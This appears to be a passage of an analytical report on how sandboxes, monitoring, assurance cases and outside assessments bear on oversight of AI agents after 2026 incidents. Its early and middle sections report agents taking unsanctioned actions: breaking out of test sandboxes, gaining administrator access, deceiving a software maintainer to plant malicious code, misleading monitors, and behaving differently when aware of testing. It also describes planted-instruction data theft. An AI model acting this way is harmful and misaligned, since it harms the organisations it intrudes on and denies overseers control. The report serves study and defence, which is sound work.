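A single incident proves that a failure is possible and, by Herley's reasoning, refutes the claim that the safeguards in place were sufficient. But incident reports rarely include the number of runs in which the failure could have occurred, and without that number nobody can calculate how often to expect another.

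AISI's case is the exception because it provides a real frequency. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 would be 10% to 36%. They weren't entirely independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The runs were part of a hard hacking exercise with open internet access and no filters, conditions very different from a programmer's ordinary work.

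Anthropic built a simulation of its most serious incident and measured how often models took a severely harmful action in it. Mythos 5 did so in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. As with the Siren test, these rates are for agents already in a bad situation. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

The number of known incidents depends heavily on who has looked for them. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had disclosed a break-in, and it found an incident from January that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Green mentions a similar case involving Google's Gemini, and reports that outside investigators keep finding traces of agents' activity on public websites. The cluster of reports in the summer of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that incidents became more common. Similarly, a company may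 have reported no incidents because it never searched for them.

### Delays and warnings

| Incident | First known activity | When people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth incident to come to light | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Anthropic, first three | April 2026 for the earliest | 24 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Probing from about April; a way out by late May | Late May 2026, with no action until 4–5 July |
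| AISI | 25 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 |

The longest delays were at Anthropic, where nobody was checking the relevant records closely. The company already monitored its internal coding agents, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that this monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

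Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If reviewers look at 5% of runs (an invented figure) and six runs contain an incident, they have about a 74% chance of missing all six. Companies can't rely on the victims to report the problem either. By the end of July, Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations affected in the first incidents, and neither had detected the intrusion.

OpenAI's delay was different because somebody had seen the warning, so better logging would not have prevented what followed. According to Green, in late May an internal team noticed an agent posting to an improvised message board and did nothing. The company acted five or six weeks later, after the agents' traffic had crashed a server. It then rebuilt the machine without fixing a known flaw in the operating system, and by 19 July agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

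Anthropic had a milder problem with its checks on training environments, the practice tasks from which models learn. Automated monitors flagged environments that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. Anthropic doesn't explain why the reviewers did this. Overload is a plausible guess, because staff were producing environments faster than Anthropic's systems could vet them. The pattern resembles approval fatigue, so measurements of how people respond to permission prompts may also be relevant to alerts, although nobody seems to have published a comparable miss rate for alerts.

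AISI was much faster. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, began examining the agent's activity within minutes, and had stopped every run within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from the institute's general network monitoring because the institute had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself.

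A person would have had time to intervene in most of these cases. The seven runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, with no human involvement. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realized from the lengths to which Mythos 5 went that this was no longer an exercise. Someone who checked in every few hours could have limited the damage without approving any actions.

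In AISI's most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's human maintainer refused it despite the agent's attempts at deception. This supports careful review of finished work by someone with a stake in it. However, it is only one case, and if a less careful maintainer had accepted malicious code, people might never have noticed. AISI writes that in several instances the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier behind it.

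### What isolation hides

Strengthening a sandbox can make delays of this kind longer because, as Anthropic puts it, "isolation reduces visibility." Claude Cowork's virtual machine, for example, contained the agent but also kept out customers' monitoring software, so the whole product appeared to that software as a single opaque process.

The event logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards are a partial remedy, because the product may not record what the customer's own tools would have recorded. If a field is missing, such as the time a file changed, the customer has the problem that Zhao and colleagues describe and cannot solve it by collecting more logs.

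Suppose, with invented numbers, that a virtual machine halves the number of harmful episodes, but that without live monitoring a company takes six days to notice each one instead of two. If damage grows in proportion to the time before detection, each episode does three times as much damage, and total damage rises by half even though the sandbox works as designed. Much harm from agents, such as the deletion of a database, doesn't grow this way, but a thief can keep using a stolen password until someone notices.

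Some failures look like normal activity even in a complete log. If planted instructions lead an agent to send data out through a service it is allowed to use, the log records a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore tries to inspect what tools return before the agent reads it, although this slows the agent down and doesn't catch everything.

Logs can also spread an attack. After the February exercise in which an employee unknowingly gave Claude Code a malicious task, Anthropic's staff shared the prompt that had worked in the company's internal chat. Someone then pointed out that some internal agents read that chat, so the staff added a marker to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Companies that use AI models to sort security logs, as OpenAI does, have reason to take similar care.

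### Did the responses restore oversight?

Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Some of its changes strengthen that layer. It moved high-risk internal tests to more robust sandboxes and asked outside partners to block internet access by default and to verify this before every evaluation. Partners should also confirm that each exercise is solvable, because agents that can't complete a task as intended tend to look for other ways to do it.

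Anthropic also added oversight by building a classifier that watches tests as they run. When a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its most advanced agents. A search of recent internal evaluations found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach outside resources, but it did find various misconfigurations that models had used.

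AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised that, before resuming them, it would tighten its controls on internet access, introduce real-time monitoring, and reassess how it designs evaluations. It had made these changes by 1 October and could restart most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Internet access is no longer a default, and staff have to justify granting it. The principle behind these changes, as AISI (2026) later stated, is that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

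Both organisations restored some oversight along with stronger isolation, unlike a company that only replaces approval prompts with a sandbox. But a model does most of the new monitoring. The classifier stops the run first, and then a person hears about the problem and decides what to do. For dangers the classifier recognises, this is probably better than asking for approval, because the run stops even if nobody reads the warning. People still depend on logs to find anything the classifier doesn't recognise.

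It is uncertain how much the monitoring recognises. Anthropic reports that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, and that auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. These results come from tests on the cases that prompted the work, so they are likely to overstate performance on unfamiliar cases.

One incident at OpenAI suggests that people have become quicker to act. Green reports that in late September the company caught an agent communicating with an outside chatbot. Isolation had failed again, but this time the company paused training runs of its newest internal model.

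Most of these measures apply to training and testing inside AI companies and their partners. Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators explicitly exempt customers who use models with the normal safeguards. A customer that has replaced permission prompts with a sandbox therefore gets no live human monitoring from these measures and has to arrange its own.

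## Expert judgement, assurance cases and outside assessment

No single measurement is enough to decide whether a team can drop its permission prompts. Counts of kernel features, reviewers' catch rates, red-team results and logs come in different units and from different conditions, so somebody has to judge the overall risk from them. They also have to decide whether to wait for better data. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed.

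### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case puts such a judgement in writing. Its writers state a main claim, usually that a system is safe enough for a particular use, break it into smaller claims, give evidence for each, and explain why the evidence supports the claims. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use the related term "safety case" and report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to adopt the practice.

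Assurance cases can easily leave out the arguments that connect evidence to claims. For example, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded in Trajectory Labs' test. To support the claim that "attackers will rarely succeed against our agents" with this result, the company deploying the agents also has to argue that its attackers will resemble the testers. A critic can accept the test result and still reject that argument.

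The table draws on published work to sketch a case that a team can safely review less in a particular sandbox. Murray and colleagues mention that a risk model could support the first claim. The next two claims adapt checks that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends outsiders make at AI companies. The last follows Zhao and colleagues, who set a limit on harm before testing any approval rule.

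| Smaller claim | Evidence | Adapted from |
|---|---|---|
| The team has identified and estimated all key hazards | Risk scenarios with estimates | Murray and colleagues |
| The sandbox restricts what it should, and agents cannot bypass it | Inspection and testing of the sandbox in use | Charnock and colleagues |
| Monitors cover the actions that matter and reliably flag harmful ones, and the right people review the flags | Tests of the monitors, records of earlier flags | Charnock and colleagues |
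| With less review, harm stays below a limit set in advance | Replayed logs, reruns or a live trial | Zhao and colleagues |

The case depends most on the last claim. A team could establish the first three and still not know whether its reviewers had been preventing harm that the sandbox allows. If the team sets the limit at the level of harm it had with prompts, testing the last claim would give it the comparison it needs, but it would probably have to run its own trial.

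A weak assurance case doesn't show that a system is dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The risk could be very low even if METR is right.

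### How confident to be in the whole argument

Suppose the main claim of an assurance case depends on ten smaller claims all being true, and assessors are 95% sure of each. If the ten are independent, confidence in the main claim is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To be 95% confident in the main claim, the assessors would have to be about 99.5% sure of each smaller one.

Murray and colleagues describe this problem and add that simple ways of combining confidence often assume, without good reason, that the claims are independent. If the assessors don't know how the ten claims are related, they can conclude from their figures only that confidence in the main claim should be between 50% and 95%. Claims about a sandbox are often related, since one wrong setting can expose files, open the network and switch off logging.

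Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating this kind of confidence in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents had usually offered a worked example with a plausible answer, rather than controlled experiments or studies of historical cases. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also produce implausible answers, and they wanted further validation before anyone used them to approve a critical system. Verendel had made much the same criticism of security metrics in 2009.

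In defence of numerical estimates, Murray and colleagues argue that a numerical prediction is much easier to prove wrong than one phrased with a word such as "significantly", and that numbers make it easier to see where people disagree. For example, two managers may both call a risk low when one means a 1% chance of serious harm this year and the other means 0.01%. If they write down their estimates for each step, they may find that they agree about the sandbox and disagree only about how many dangerous commands a reviewer would catch, which an experiment could help settle.

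This is a good reason to write estimates down, but it doesn't answer Graydon and Holloway's objection to the calculations that combine such estimates into one figure.

### A risk model built from estimates

Murray and colleagues combine estimates by modelling the events that lead to harm. They treat risk as the product of how often a chain of events begins, how likely the whole chain is to happen, and how much harm follows. Their method has six steps:

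1. Choose representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each necessary tactic succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these values for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that could show how much an AI model would help.
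5. Estimate how the values change with the indicators.
6. Combine everything into a distribution of total risk.

Historical data is scarce, so most values come from experts. The researchers use the IDEA protocol, in which experts make separate estimates, discuss them, and revise them before the results are combined. Each expert gives a most likely value and a confidence interval. Because few people know both AI and the relevant field, the researchers also explore using AI models as estimators. They first compare the models' estimates with human ones. Close agreement would show that a model can stand in for the experts, but the experts may be wrong.

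A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for each factor from the experts' distributions, multiplies the values to get a total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups of attackers each make ten attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $100,000. Multiplying these gives $100,000 a year. Now suppose the 90% interval for each of the four numbers runs from a third of its central value to three times that value.

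| How the four errors are related | 90% interval for yearly damage |
|---|---|
| Independent | $11,000 to $900,000 |
| All in the same direction | $1,200 to $8.1 million |

(These intervals assume that each factor follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.)

Even with independent errors, the average outcome is about $244,000, because the bad outcomes lie much further from the centre than the good ones. Multiplying the most typical values would therefore understate expected damage by more than half. The second row is a reason to choose experts with different backgrounds, since people who rely on the same few reports may well all be too optimistic. Murray and colleagues discuss work by Wisakanto and colleagues, who use bands that each span orders of magnitude where experts can't give precise values.

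The researchers have tested their method mostly on cyberattacks in which people use AI. They intend it to cover loss of control over AI systems too, but expect it to need adapting for other fields. A model of a sandboxed agent would have to include harm that starts with the agent's own actions as well as harm that starts with attackers. Its estimates of what reviewers catch would have the same weaknesses as the experiments described earlier.

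Validating a model's outputs requires comparing its predictions with what happens. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no effect, the modellers should review it. This works best for common harms. If a model predicts ten independent incidents a year, the chance of a year with none is 1 in 22,000, so such a year would mean the model is almost certainly wrong. If it predicts one incident in ten years, about 90% of years will have none, so a year without incidents is almost no evidence either way.

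Modellers could check their experts' estimates on more frequent events, such as blocked commands or leaked test passwords. If only half the true values fell within the experts' 90% intervals, the intervals would be too narrow. Someone would still have to argue that experts who predict blocked commands well also predict rare disasters well.

The US aviation regulator sets a numerical limit on failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. According to Murray and colleagues, these failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that testing alone cannot demonstrate rates this low.

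### Anthropic's rating of Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and reviews each of the company's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models), tentatively agreed. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes how Anthropic decides marginal cases this way: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He still thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

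The rating was "very low" until the summer, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and raised it to "low" because incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain how its models behave. In September it kept the rating at "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model refers readers to the company's August risk report for the reasoning. Mowshowitz describes the corresponding section for Mythos 5.2 as a "delta", an account of what has changed, so most of the argument is still the one from August.

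That argument concerns models with powerful access inside an organisation, such as Anthropic itself or a government. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises it. Anthropic describes eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or copying itself to outside computers. It then divides the risk that arises without anybody engineering it into three kinds of misalignment. For each kind, it multiplies three terms, which are roughly how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the safeguards are to fail.

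| Kind of misalignment | How likely | Harm | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, in a wide range of situations | Very low | Not stated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, in specific situations | Low, combined with harm | See left | Low |

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the most important support for these levels is Anthropic's argument, which isn't in the table, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These are abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. Finding no severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none if a model can't hide its misbehaviour, but most of the other low ratings lose their support if it can.

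The rating therefore rests mainly on the models' behaviour and abilities, then on monitoring, and least visibly on containment. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) roughly shows this balance. Claims about what the models can do and are inclined to do take up about 26 pages, and claims that safeguards would limit the harm take up about ten. About six pages of an appendix cover monitoring after the fact. Two short entries on sandboxing follow, alongside others on reviews of code changes and the security of model weights, the files that make up a model.

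The argument about monitoring is that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts to cause a catastrophe, many would happen where Anthropic monitors activity, the monitors would detect at least one, and staff would then limit the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes ten attempts, each has an 80% chance of happening in a monitored place, and monitors detect half of those. If the detections are independent, the chance that all ten go unnoticed is only about 0.6%. But if the model disguises its attempts in a way that is equally likely to fool the monitors every time or never, that chance is about 50%.

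Independence is doubtful here too. In tests that followed the summer's incidents, some of Anthropic's monitors treated Mythos 5's claims that nothing was real as true, and an explanation that misleads a monitor once may mislead it again. The chain also covers only reversible harm. Anthropic makes a separate argument about irreversible harm, such as a model copying itself elsewhere, where stopping the first attempt matters much more.

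Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence about behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a figure from the Mythos 5.2 system card. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated behavioural tests, and in 43% of transcripts a judge found signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is reasonable, because the rating depends on the model behaving similarly in tests and in real use.

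Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the new model was less inclined to leave sandboxes in controlled tests. Those sandboxes were deliberately weak, so the result is evidence about the model's inclinations and adds little to the missing evidence on how well sandboxes contain it. The result is somewhat reassuring for a company that runs Mythos 5.2 in a badly configured sandbox, but the company still doesn't know whether its sandbox works.

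METR (2026) tested how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research, working mainly through the same kind of interface that customers use. This outside test, published with the model, does not address containment either.

The "low" rating may well be right for the catastrophes it covers. It has little bearing on a team that wants to drop its permission prompts, because an agent that deleted the team's database would cause far less harm than Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe requires. Anthropic considers outside use less risky than its own partly because customers use the models less, and with more caution, but a customer that removes human review is becoming less cautious.

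### Letting assessors inside

Most outside evaluators have tested models without seeing the sandboxes, permissions and monitoring around them. Charnock and colleagues proposed in September 2026 that AI companies host embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The assessments would cover how companies use AI internally, and evaluators would examine the monitoring of agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict them, and the alignment of the models.

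The evaluators could inspect the sandboxes, read agent logs and incident reports, and interview staff. They might then learn things that an outside test can't show, such as whether the sandbox in use has the settings its designers intended and whether anyone reads the alerts.

Two early trials show that assessors working inside an AI company can find real weaknesses quickly, but that much depends on the access the company grants. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis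 to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. If the company refused a request for information, it would have to give the evaluators a reason. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The researchers acknowledge drawbacks, including the staff time required and the risk that evaluators see trade secrets, and suggest vetting, supervision and agreed terms to limit these problems.

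In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Publishing terms vary considerably across these arrangements and three earlier METR assessments.

| Assessment | What evaluators could see | Company's power over publication |
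|---|---|---|
| METR, Mythos 5.2 before release | The model through its interface, some company information | Could review and edit the text |
| METR, misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto or redact |
| METR, research automation section of the same report | A private version and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
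| METR at Anthropic, from October | Employee-like access | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto |
| Four organisations at OpenAI, from November | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic didn't use its strongest powers over the review of the misalignment section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions and that they, as reviewers, changed none of their conclusions. But readers can learn this only about published reviews. If a company can veto a review, the published ones may be more favourable than reviews overall, so the loss of the veto in October matters more than how rarely anyone used it.

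Evaluators have published disagreements under weaker terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, contrary to the company's judgement. METR had access to much more than the public report.

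OpenAI's power to request publication delays could matter especially for sandboxes, because a short delay gives the company time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. During a long delay, however, customers and other developers keep relying on a claim that evaluators already know is wrong. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish than METR's six staff.

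These assessments cover the companies' own use of agents. They don't cover the settings of a business that buys Claude Code or Codex and turns off the approval prompts, although that business may benefit if evaluators find flaws in tools that the companies also sell.

### What published sources ask of a containment claim

No single standard seems to exist for claiming that a sandbox keeps an agent's risk below a given level, but several sources call for parts of one.

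Littlewood and colleagues wanted any figure for security to come with a stated threat. For an agent, that means saying whether the claim covers threats from the user, the model or an outside attacker, and what it leaves out. Andronchik and Lokhmakov did this in their study of five sandboxes.

The claim also needs evidence about the sandbox as it runs. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators examine the restrictions on working agents and try to bypass them. A design document isn't enough because a sandbox may not be configured as designed. Anthropic found misconfigurations in its own sandboxes, though it reports that none led to a compromise of outside systems. Before each change to its agents' access, a customer could run the internet access check that Anthropic now asks of its partners.

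Comparing harm with and without a person approving actions has the least support in current practice. Herley's remedy depends on this comparison, but none of the three areas that Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to examine includes it. Evaluators with access to staff and logs would be in a good position to make the comparison if a company agreed.

Murray and colleagues ask for an uncertainty range with every estimate, and Charnock and colleagues ask evaluators to publish the main limitations of their findings. Correcting a published report can matter as much as giving ranges. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) in April and clarified three days later that its red team had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not all of it. Readers of the first version could have thought the test covered much more.

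Finally, a claim needs conditions that trigger reassessment. Charnock and colleagues recommend a targeted investigation after any serious incident or material change. Anthropic reassessed after the summer's incidents and moved its rating from "very low" to "low", but models now change faster than the documents that describe them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the August report covers events only up to 15 July, a gap that would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. Mythos 5.2 came out nearly four months after that date.
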